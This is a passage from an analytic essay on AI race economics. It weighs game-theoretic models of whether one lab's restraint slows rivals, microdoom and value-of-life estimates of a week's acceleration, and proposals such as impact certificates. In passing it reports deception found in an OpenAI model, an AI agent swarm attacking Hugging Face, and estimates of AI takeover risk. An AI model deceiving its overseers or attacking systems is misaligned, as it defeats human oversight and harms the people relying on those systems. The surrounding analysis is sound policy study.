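### If only one lab slows down

If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace by itself, its rivals reduce their own research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. The share is only slightly higher for milder restraint. A lab that alone cuts its research to 10% of its computing power achieves 30% of the reduction that a common 10% limit would.

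Most of the improvement comes from the lab's own work being safer. Gan's formulas imply that if the rivals had not reacted, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to 61%. The lab's influence on its rivals accounts for about 4 percentage points of the 18-point drop.

That influence could even go the other way. When one lab drops back, each remaining rival has a better chance at the prize, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But the remaining rivals are in a closer contest with each other, which makes a head start worth more. With three labs, if one slows down slightly, the others slow down too when the prize is worth more than three times a lab's ordinary business, and speed up when it is worth less. Gan's baseline is exactly three times, where the two effects of a small slowdown cancel out and only a larger one makes the rivals slow down.

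By the same formulas, restraint also lowers the lab's expected payoff by about a fifth, even after counting its better chance of survival. The lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in eighty. A lab that cared only about its own payoff would not hold back, and a voluntary pledge by all three labs would not last, since each would gain by breaking it.

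### What the numbers depend on

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause, accounting for 56% of the gap on average.

Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities, then chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore can't show that real labs race because of the prize. It shows how strongly the prize would have to attract them if they do spend half their computing power this way and the other assumptions are right. With κ halved, racing labs take 29 months and the risk is 49%. With κ doubled, they take less than 15 months and the risk is 81%.

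The 69 months depend mainly on how much safety researchers learn from waiting. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment about a different policy, in which the government caps the risk each company may take. If researchers learned nothing from waiting, even a common rule would not slow the labs down, because delay would only prolong the danger. The method also fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, where no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed 50%.

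The number of labs also matters. Two racing labs would take about 28 months with a 53% risk, while four would take less than 15 months with an 81% risk. These figures assume that adding a lab does not by itself add danger when everyone moves at the same pace. If each new lab brings its own danger, labs may slow down in response, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

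The model assumes that labs choose a pace once and never change it, and this is the assumption that matters most for judging restraint. It means a lab in the model can't offer to slow down if its rival does, or speed up again if it finds that the rival has cheated. Such responses could make one lab's restraint much more or much less effective.

### Whether greater danger slows the race

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a case in which one firm's restraint can lead its rival to stop. In its model, two firms develop AI until each decides to stop for good, and the danger lasts only while at least one of them is still advancing the frontier. Once one firm has stopped, the other weighs how fast its profits would grow if it pulled ahead against the risk of disaster. If another month of development would raise its profits by 5% but carry an 8% risk of disaster, it prefers to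 stop too.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard exceeds this growth in profits, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. Greater danger makes them stop earlier. But competition can still make them go further than a firm without a rival would.

This result depends on fast and reliable information. If news of a stop arrives slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops would lose too much before its rival responds. The same happens if each firm suspects that the other would never stop whatever it saw. Faster news can be harmful when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

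A second model by the same economists lets firms slow down and speed up again. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of a racing firm's speed, and the firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one is ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's lowers them at rate β. If the hazard is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, there are three ranges:

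- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace and they race.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping a safe pace is stable and constant racing is not.

For example, suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 4% a month, its rival's lowers them by 3%, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. The firms race if the hazard is below 0.5% a month, and constant racing stops being stable above 2%. In between, both firms would be better off at the safe pace, but one firm slowing down isn't enough to get them there. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows for a rival that keeps racing loses about 1.5% of its expected profits, which is enough to deter it. Secrecy makes cooperation harder in the middle range, because a firm that hides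 its latest models can build a longer lead before its rival finds out.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. Two players decide when to deploy a powerful AI at a cost I. With probability q it is safe and worth V to whoever deploys first. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

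deploying first: qV − (1 − q)D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − q)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. The player deploys whenever V exceeds I/q, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds [I + (1 − q)D]/q. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

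Suppose I is 1, q is one half and D is 10. A player will deploy when the AI is worth more than 2, although deployment has a positive expected value only when the AI is worth more than 12. If D rises to 100, deployment has a positive expected value only above 102, but the player will still deploy above 2, so the greater danger does not make racing any less likely.

Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. If a player believes its own AI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5, it will think that deploying first lowers the probability of disaster by 0.1, which is worth 1 when D is 10. That covers the whole cost, so the player would deploy even if the AI had no commercial value. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and cites Amodei's argument for staying at the frontier as an example. The premium grows with D, so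 players who think a disaster would be worse have more reason to race. Two rivals may each believe they are the more careful one, but at least one of them must be wrong.

The models reach different conclusions about danger because they make different assumptions about what happens when a player holds back. Tan assumes that the rival then deploys an equally dangerous system, so waiting saves nobody. In *Racing to Ruin*, the rival sees the stop and stops too, so holding back removes the danger. Gan's model falls between these two, because one lab's delay removes only that lab's part of the danger. In a related model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, cooperation becomes stable when the danger exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that this model describes players who have not yet begun to race. That reply is persuasive only if racing players can't see or influence each other's decisions,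 and whether AI labs can do so is a question of fact.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, agree with Tan that firms may race even when winning has a negative expected value, but in their model this happens only above a critical market size. They also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. This broadly agrees with Gan and with Armstrong and colleagues. Several models therefore support the claim that more competitors mean more danger, though there are exceptions.

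The models differ more on openness. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take greater risks when they know more about each other's abilities, whereas in both models by Fudenberg and Koh, secrecy can prevent cooperation. The teams in Armstrong's model choose their precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead them to take fewer. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models can also use the information to check whether a rival is holding back and respond if it isn't. Outside evaluators are therefore more likely to help if they report whether a lab has slowed down than if they report how close it is to its rivals.

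### An experiment on falling behind

In all these models, developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them, with each person playing a technology company.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved the player's company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Two Safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

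A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the player's proportion of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

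The results about rivals come from later, exploratory analysis. When the players were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). When both had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). It also disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices is considerably stronger than the evidence for the claim in the paper's title.

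The two effects are also hard to separate. A player falls a step behind only if the opponent chooses Unsafe two more times than they do, so a player who is behind has also seen more reckless play. If that player then chooses Unsafe, they may be afraid of losing or retaliating. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their figures as the effect of one choice on the next.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken without one. The setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, while a catastrophe caused by an AI lab would harm everyone. Online volunteers playing for points may behave differently from executives with boards, investors and lawyers. The experiment is mild evidence that one lab's carelessness spreads to others, but it doesn't show whether restraint spreads between competing companies.

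### Pacing and the White House accord

Lab leaders have described their position much as Fudenberg and Koh do. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

His September essay proposed a way to reach one. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He wanted outsiders to confirm that companies had taken enough time to make their models safe. His plan has three steps:

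1. Each company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this could be illegal without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

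The step Anthropic took alone does not require it to slow down. In Gan's model, the step would change nothing, because it doesn't affect what a lab gains from speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, it could matter a great deal, because it would help rivals learn sooner whether Anthropic was holding back. But a company learns nothing about its rivals from its own openness, so the full benefit would come only when others did the same.

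Other companies responded. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called it a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. A limit on speed can protect whoever is ahead, which is one reason competing companies may need a government to set it.

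On September 29, the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan describes in detail. Each company promised to monitor the abilities and alignment of its models, set up an internal team to make sure the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not address how fast companies may develop AI.

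Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speed. The accord could still reduce the risk if it made labs put more effort into safety, but they would use some of the extra safety to go faster. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing labs would use the other 75% for capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed to the 25% requirement would lower the chance to 4%.

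Labs that behaved this way would have no computing power left for their customers, which no real company could afford. The model allows this because it ignores income from customers during the race, so it probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up. It also doesn't measure whether auditors would catch a dangerous AI system before it did harm, though catching such systems is the accord's main purpose. Gan's narrower point, that audits alone do not limit speed, doesn't depend on these details.

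### One lab's part and the missing rule's

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model, compared with a common rule. The formulas also give the risk when some labs race at full speed and the rest keep to the rule's pace, if nobody reacts to anyone else:

| Labs racing | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last lab to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | |
| One | 39% | 34 points |
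| Two | 61% | 22 points |
| Three | 75% | 14 points |

The later labs add less because some of the catastrophes they could cause would have happened anyway. If responsibility is divided by Shapley value, each lab is responsible for 23 points. If each is responsible only for the difference it makes, the figure is 14, or 18 including its influence on its rivals. A lab that broke a rule the other two were keeping would be responsible for at least 34, so the same conduct makes more than twice as much difference when the others are holding back.

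On these figures, one lab acting alone could prevent roughly a quarter of the harm from racing, and preventing the other three quarters would require its rivals to change as well. That larger part is due to the missing rule, and the blame for it belongs to whoever could have made the rule and didn't, including governments and the labs themselves. By Friedenberg and Halpern's method, the labs' share of that blame depends on how much they would have had to sacrifice to reach an agreement. The September accord suggests that six companies can reach an agreement when the White House asks, though an agreement on speed would be harder to reach and might break competition law.

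A lab that campaigns against a speed limit, or hides its progress so that rivals can't tell whether it is holding back, is responsible for more than its own 18 points. If its opposition makes a common rule ten percentage points less likely, that adds about 7 points to the expected risk, even if the lab's own models never cause harm. By the same calculation, a lab that makes a rule ten percentage points more likely does more than a third as much good as one that slows down alone.

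How far a lab can excuse itself by pointing to its rivals depends on which model fits. If the danger is low enough that firms always race, a lab that slows down will be overtaken, and only a government or a binding agreement can change that. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of danger, labs race only because each expects the others to, and they could all keep a safe pace without a law. A lab in that range that says its rivals would never slow down may be helping to keep them racing.

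## What a week of acceleration costs or gains

The percentages in Gan's model apply to a whole race. Most of the actions people argue about, such as releasing a model or publishing a paper, shift the arrival of powerful AI by days or weeks and change the risk by a small fraction of a percentage point. Changes this small can be measured in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so a percentage point is 10,000 microdooms. With eight billion people alive, a microdoom of extinction risk means 8,000 expected deaths. The earlier examples used a risk of 1 in 100,000 per week, which is ten microdooms per week.

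### Forty-nine microdooms for a career

A calculation from 2023 used microdooms to estimate how much good one more career in AI safety would do. It started from 350 people in the field, an ideal workforce of 100,000, and a guess that going from no safety workers to the ideal number would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. It also assumed logarithmic returns, so that going from 100 people to 200 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A curve of this kind is

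risk removed by n people = 20 points × ln(1 + n) / ln(100,001)

On this curve the 351st person averts 49 microdooms, which matches the published result.

The weak part of this estimate is the assumption that an ideal workforce would lower the risk by 20 points. Nobody measured that figure, and the result changes in proportion to it. If the reduction were only 2 points, the extra career would avert 5 microdooms. The curve also credits the first 350 people with 10.2 points, which implies that by 2023 the field had already achieved more than half of what 100,000 people ever could. The result also depends heavily on the size of the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) reports about 1,100 full-time workers by 2025, and at that size the next career averts only 16 microdooms.

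Other versions of the calculation gave results ranging from 10 microdooms, assuming returns don't diminish, to an average of 286, assuming a few people do most of the good. Each version divides an assumed reduction in risk among workers, so the results don't confirm one another. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a figure built from guesses needs a large adjustment towards what one expected before doing the calculation, and that people rarely adjust enough.

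### What people would pay to avoid the risk

Economists value small risks of death by asking what people would give up to avoid them. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life. US government agencies use a value of about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

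Jones (2025) applied this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than American GDP per head, which is about $85,000, but it protects all the years a person has left, perhaps forty. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, spreading the $100,000 over that period comes to 5–10% of income per year.

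How much to spend also depends on whether spending works. If s is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk, Jones's rule is

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The value of life here is about 180 times what a person consumes in a year. Jones thinks it plausible that 1% more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of its size, which makes the effectiveness 0.01. With a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so spending about 1.8% of GDP is worthwhile.

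Optimal spending is much higher in Jones's full model. In its main case, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random, optimal spending averaged more than 8% of GDP. In some cases it is best to spend nothing, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. None of these results gives any weight to future generations.

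Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits there is little reason to think that response was the right size. He also assumes that AI will be developed and asks only how much to spend on making it safer, so his percentages don't measure the value of a delay. We would also need to know how much safer a delay makes AI.

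### What a year of delay might do

Nobody can measure this, and the published figures are judgments. The most detailed come from Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, who sorted possible futures by how much political will there is to deal with the danger. Charbel Raphael lists the risk of an AI takeover under each plan:

| Plan | Time available for safety work | Risk of takeover |
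|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years, through strong international cooperation | 7% |
| B | 1–3 years, secured by the US government | 13% |
| C | 2–9 months, from a leading company's own head start | 20% |
| D | A small team with limited computing power and little support | 45% |
| E | Even less political will | 75% |

At the midpoint of each range, going from Plan C to Plan B adds about a year and a half and removes 7 points, or 4.5 points per year. Going from B to A adds another eight years and removes 6 points, or 0.75 per year. Early delay seems to do much more good than later delay. But a government willing to secure three years would probably also enforce better safety work during them, so the extra time accounts for only part of the reduction.

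Another forecaster put the risk at 60% if AI with human-level abilities arrives between 2025 and 2030, and at 50% if it arrives between 2040 and 2060. The risk therefore falls by a little under half a percentage point for each year AI arrives later. The comparison is between a world where AI proves easy to build and one where it proves hard, so a deliberate delay might have a different effect.

The 35 points that Gan's model assumes for an early 12-month pause are at the high end. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks losing control of AI is more likely than not at the current pace, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He wants the United States and China to slow progress so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years. If the delay lasted a dozen years and eliminated a 50% risk, each year would remove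 about 4 points on average.

At the low end, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) argues that the risk is very low to begin with and that delay would not meaningfully reduce it. Aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and Barnett expects the same of AI. People could not learn this way from an accident that killed everyone. One reader replied that people find it harder to adapt when a technology changes very quickly, which is a reason to prefer a slower pace even if Barnett is right about how safety improves.

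Barnett wrote in January 2026 that he saw no empirical basis for thinking current models' good behavior was an elaborate deception. The deception OpenAI later found in GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that earlier models were only pretending to behave well, but it makes his confidence harder to share. It also partly fits his view, because OpenAI found the problem by building and testing the model.

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the starting risk. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe can't also think that each year of delay removes 4 percentage points. People also disagree about what else happens during a delay. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that safe superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it leaves people exposed to those dangers for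 longer. On this reasoning, delay tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined. A delay could also make AI more dangerous if a war broke out in the meantime, or if chips piled up and progress then resumed suddenly.

### A week, worked through

Suppose, for illustration, that a year of delay removes one percentage point of extinction risk and a year of acceleration adds the same amount. One percentage point is 10,000 microdooms, so a week changes the risk by about 190. Among 340 million Americans, that is about 65,000 expected deaths. Valuing each life at $10 million makes the week worth about $650 billion. The American economy produces about $560 billion in a week, so on these assumptions the country would lose less by shutting down for a week than by letting AI arrive a week early.

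The next table changes this base case in one respect at a time.

| Change to the base case | Microdooms per week | Value of a week's delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | $650 billion |
| A year of delay removes 0.1 points | 19 | $65 billion |
| A year of delay removes 4.5 points | 870 | $2.9 trillion |
| A year of delay removes 35 points | 6,700 | $23 trillion |
| A year of delay adds 0.1 points | −19 | −$65 billion |
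| A life is worth $5 million | 190 | $330 billion |
| Everyone in the world counts, at $10 million each | 190 | $15 trillion |
| Everyone in the world counts, at $5,000 each | 190 | $7.7 billion |

The $5,000 in the last row is roughly what GiveWell's recommended charities need to save a life, so it suits a donor who wants to know what else the money could do. The $10 million reflects what Americans would give up for their own safety. Both are reasonable, but they differ by a factor of 2,000. Combining the least favorable positive assumptions about risk and price gives less than $1 billion for a week, and the most favorable give more than $500 trillion, about 700,000 times as much.

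The largest figures also apply the method to risks too large for it. The $10 million comes from people's choices about tiny risks, and nobody could pay several years' income to avoid a large one. A figure in the trillions can therefore show how bad a loss would be without being an amount anyone could pay to prevent it.

In the base case, Christiano's estimate that ChatGPT accelerated AI development by one to four weeks implies a loss of $650 billion to $2.6 trillion. But that assumes a week lost in 2022 mattered as much as a week lost later. Amodei, who thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, would presumably put the loss much lower. Anyone using such figures to set a tax would also have to decide how much a week's value depends on when it was lost.

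### The lives a faster arrival could save

The calculation so far omits the deaths that a week's delay would cause if powerful AI would cure diseases. About 170,000 people die every day, or 1.2 million a week. If AI would eventually prevent nearly all of these deaths, and every week of delay postpones the cures by a week, then a week of delay would lead to 1.2 million more deaths. An extinction risk of 150 microdooms amounts to the same number of expected deaths, so the base case's 190 microdooms only just justify the delay. This holds even if the cures took ten years to develop after powerful AI arrived, because starting a week sooner would bring them a week sooner, unless something else, such as clinical trials, was holding them up.

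Barnett accepts the comparison. He would gladly delay AI by a year to remove 10 percentage points of extinction risk, but not by a decade to remove 1 point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At 170,000 deaths a day, the figure is closer to 620 million. His examples imply that a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes 10 points of risk but not if it removes 0.1, so they don't show what he would do in the base case.

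Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

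(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%. These limits concern average length of life, and they don't show that such risks are acceptable. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

They also apply only to a choice between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's models of when to launch, the risk falls each year as safety research advances. Rearranging the formula for the simplest one shows that another year's wait increases life expectancy if

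yearly fall in AI risk > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

Here p is the risk at launch, m₀ is the share of people who die each year before superintelligence, and m₁ is the share who would die each year after a successful launch. m₀ is multiplied by 1 − p because people who die while waiting lose a very long life only if the launch would have succeeded. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at 0.07%. When the risk is between 10% and 20%, a year's wait has to lower it by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is more than the 1 point in the base case.

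But a death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but most people now alive are unlikely to die soon. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 0.8% of the world's population per year. At that rate, a year's wait has to remove only about 0.6 percentage points of risk, and the base case meets that threshold. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best wait is eight months at Bostrom's rate and about a decade at the actual death rate.

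Other considerations can favor either waiting or hurrying. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer if superintelligence would only give them extra years, but may want to hurry if it would also make life much better. Old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from speed. Young people have more time to wait, though many would like their parents to live to see the cures.

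Bostrom also argues that some weeks matter far more than others. Once a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects the risk to fall fastest in the following weeks and months. In many of his scenarios it is best to get there quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, someone who speeds up early research may do no harm, or even some good, while someone who cuts a week from the final tests does a great deal of harm. But the plan needs a developer who is able to stop at the critical moment, and faster early research may leave several rivals close together then. Bostrom acknowledges that leads are short and that a competitive race leaves less room for a pause.

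In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, as mostly an argument for rushing, and finds AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from haste than a younger person, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom's calculation deliberately counts only people now alive. In the online discussion of the paper, a reply apparently by Bostrom adds that he wouldn't endorse this stance all things considered.

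### The growth it could bring

Faster economic growth is another benefit. In a 2024 paper, Jones studied an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has some chance of killing everyone. Whether the risk was worth taking depended heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Jones says he was surprised to find that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

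A rough calculation shows how much the acceptable risk from AI depends on how people value extra money. Suppose that a life with 40 years left is worth 180 years of consumption, or about 4.5 for each remaining year, and that AI would make everyone ten times richer. If each doubling of income is worth the same to people, the extra wealth adds 2.3 to that 4.5, and they should accept up to a 34% chance of death to get it. If the value of extra money declines faster, as Jones assumes in his 2025 paper, the wealth adds only 0.9 and the maximum acceptable risk is 17%. Under that assumption, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of no more than 18%, because it would add at most 1 to the value of each year.

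We can estimate what a week is worth the same way. Suppose AI raises the growth of consumption from 2% to 10% a year for the next forty years. Starting a week earlier makes people about 0.15% richer at every later date. Americans consume about $19 trillion a year, so they initially gain $29 billion a year. Discounted at 1% a year, the total over forty years is about $970 billion if each doubling of income is worth the same, and about $260 billion if the value of extra income falls faster as people get richer, as Jones assumes.

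Avoiding a week of deaths is worth another $510 billion to Americans, assuming the worldwide death rate and $10 million per death. A week's acceleration is then worth between $770 billion and $1.5 trillion, more than the $650 billion cost of the added extinction risk. On these assumptions, speeding up AI does good, and a delay is worthwhile only if each year of it reduces extinction risk by at least 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points.

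But these assumptions are generous. They leave out the chance that the benefits never arrive, and they value the remaining years of people who die, most of whom are old, as highly as those of an average American. If AI prevented only half of all deaths and raised growth to 4%, the week would be worth $380 billion to $500 billion, and speeding AI up would do harm. So at around one point of risk per year, whether speeding AI up helps or harms depends on how good powerful AI turns out to be. Greenblatt's 4.5 points would justify delay even under the generous assumptions, while a risk of a tenth of a point would not justify delay under either set of assumptions.

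### Whether developers already bear the risk

Some people who favor speed doubt that AI companies have any reason to go faster than is good for everyone. They argue that developers have a strong personal interest in avoiding disaster, because AI that killed everybody would kill them too, and that developers also bear much of the financial risk. One defender of this view adds that politicians can win credit at home for slowing AI down while the whole world shares the losses, so some pressures make development slower than is best.

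Their own risk of death gives executives a real but weak incentive not to accelerate. In the base case, a week of acceleration adds 190 microdooms to an executive's risk of death, a personal cost of about $1,900 if he values his life at $10 million. If he values it at $1 billion, the cost is $190,000, which is still tiny compared with what a week's lead could be worth to a leading AI company. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that selfish people who value their own survival should take even bigger gambles than are rational for humanity as a whole, presumably because they will die of old age without the technology and give no weight to later generations.

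A better version of the argument is that companies also fail to capture most of the good they do. A lab whose AI cures a disease earns only part of what the cure is worth to patients. A company has too little reason to hurry when the benefits go to others, so we can't tell whether AI is moving too fast just because there is an externality. That depends on whether a week of acceleration does more harm or good, which in turn depends on the estimates of risk.

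The same defender argued that if labs felt trapped in a race they would all prefer to slow down, they would lobby for rules that slowed everyone, and he had not seen them do so. Amodei's call for agreed limits on pace is some evidence against him, but the White House accord set no such limit, so this test is not yet decisive.

### Thorstad's objections

Many writers on existential risk would say that all these figures are far too small because they leave out everyone who might live in the future. If 10²³ people could eventually live, averting one microdoom would save 10¹⁷ lives in expectation, and getting cures a week earlier would hardly matter by comparison. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this argument is much weaker than it looks.

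His simplest model has a constant chance r of extinction in every century, and each century that humanity survives has the same value v. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

If people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks as they are, the expected value rises by f × v, where v is the value of one century. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth one century, whether that risk was 1% or 50%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future being protected is correspondingly shorter. In this model, great danger to humanity doesn't imply that reducing the danger is overwhelmingly important, though people who believe we are in great danger often conclude that it is.

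The microdoom is also hard to use as a measure under this model. If every century carries the same risk, humanity is certain to die out eventually. Making this century safer only postpones extinction, so it averts no microdooms of the total risk. One reader of the 2023 calculation pointed out that two people may agree on how much a project lowers the risk over a given period but disagree a hundredfold about how many microdooms it averts, because one of them expects the dangerous period to last a hundred times as long.

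Getting through this century again has astronomical value if the danger is temporary. If the risk stays at 20% per century, getting through this one is worth five centuries in expectation, but if the risk then falls to 0.1% for good, it is worth about a thousand. According to *Summary*, a forum post on Thorstad's paper, the argument works only if the "time of perils" lasts less than 50 centuries, the risk then stays below 1% per century, and centuries grow more valuable. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a drop in risk, including that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, and finds none of them convincing.

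Barnett objects to the astronomical figure on other grounds. Unlike an asteroid that destroyed all complex life, AI systems that destroyed humanity might build their own civilization and spread through space. In that case, he argues, the loss is the eight billion people now alive, and it has to be weighed against the lives that faster AI could save. This argument holds only if the AI civilization would be about as valuable as a human one. One participant in an online debate guessed that it would have 10–30% of the value, which would still leave an astronomical loss. Barnett also argues that people can't predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, and that nobody would accept such a forecast as a reason to go to war.

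The calculations based on the value of a statistical life avoid most of this. Jones gives no weight to future generations and still finds that large spending is usually justified. The $650 billion in the base case counts only living Americans. If Thorstad is right, though, the lives saved and growth gained by moving faster have to be weighed on equal terms, and nobody can dismiss them by pointing to the distant future.

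Another reply is that superintelligence could end the time of perils. As McAleese suggests, a safe one might remove most other threats to humanity, and the future would then be long and valuable. That makes surviving AI important again, but it is also a reason to hurry, because people remain exposed to the other threats until superintelligence arrives. In Binder's model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than the other threats add. One participant in the online debates put the break-even point for people who care most about the long-run future at between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points per year, or 2 to 19 microdooms per week. The base case's 190 microdooms per week is at least ten times that, although it barely outweighed a week of ordinary deaths.

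## Proposals to make those who accelerate pay

A lab that speeds up AI bears only part of the risk it adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Economists usually recommend charging whoever causes an externality. But acceleration is so hard to measure that the main proposals would charge for something related, such as computing power, profits or accidents. Impact certificates would instead pay people for the good they have done.

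### Impact certificates

An impact certificate is a tradable claim on the credit for a project, which funders buy once they know the results. *Impact Markets*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the idea with the example of a plan to rid Senegal of malaria. Ordinary charities turn down the plan, which needs $1 million, so investors put up the money in return for the certificate. If the plan works and does $5 million worth of good, a foundation buys the certificate for $5 million. If it fails, the investors lose their money.

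The foundation only has to recognize which projects worked, not predict which ones will. Suppose each project costs $1 million and a quarter of them succeed. A foundation that can't predict which will succeed spends $4 million per success, while an investor whose picks succeed half the time spends $2 million. If the foundation buys the investor's successes at a price between those two, the foundation saves money and the investor makes a profit.

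Paying for research after its effects are known would suit AI safety research, whose value often takes years to judge. A foundation could wait to see whether a new technique had made AI safer or had mainly helped labs build stronger models.

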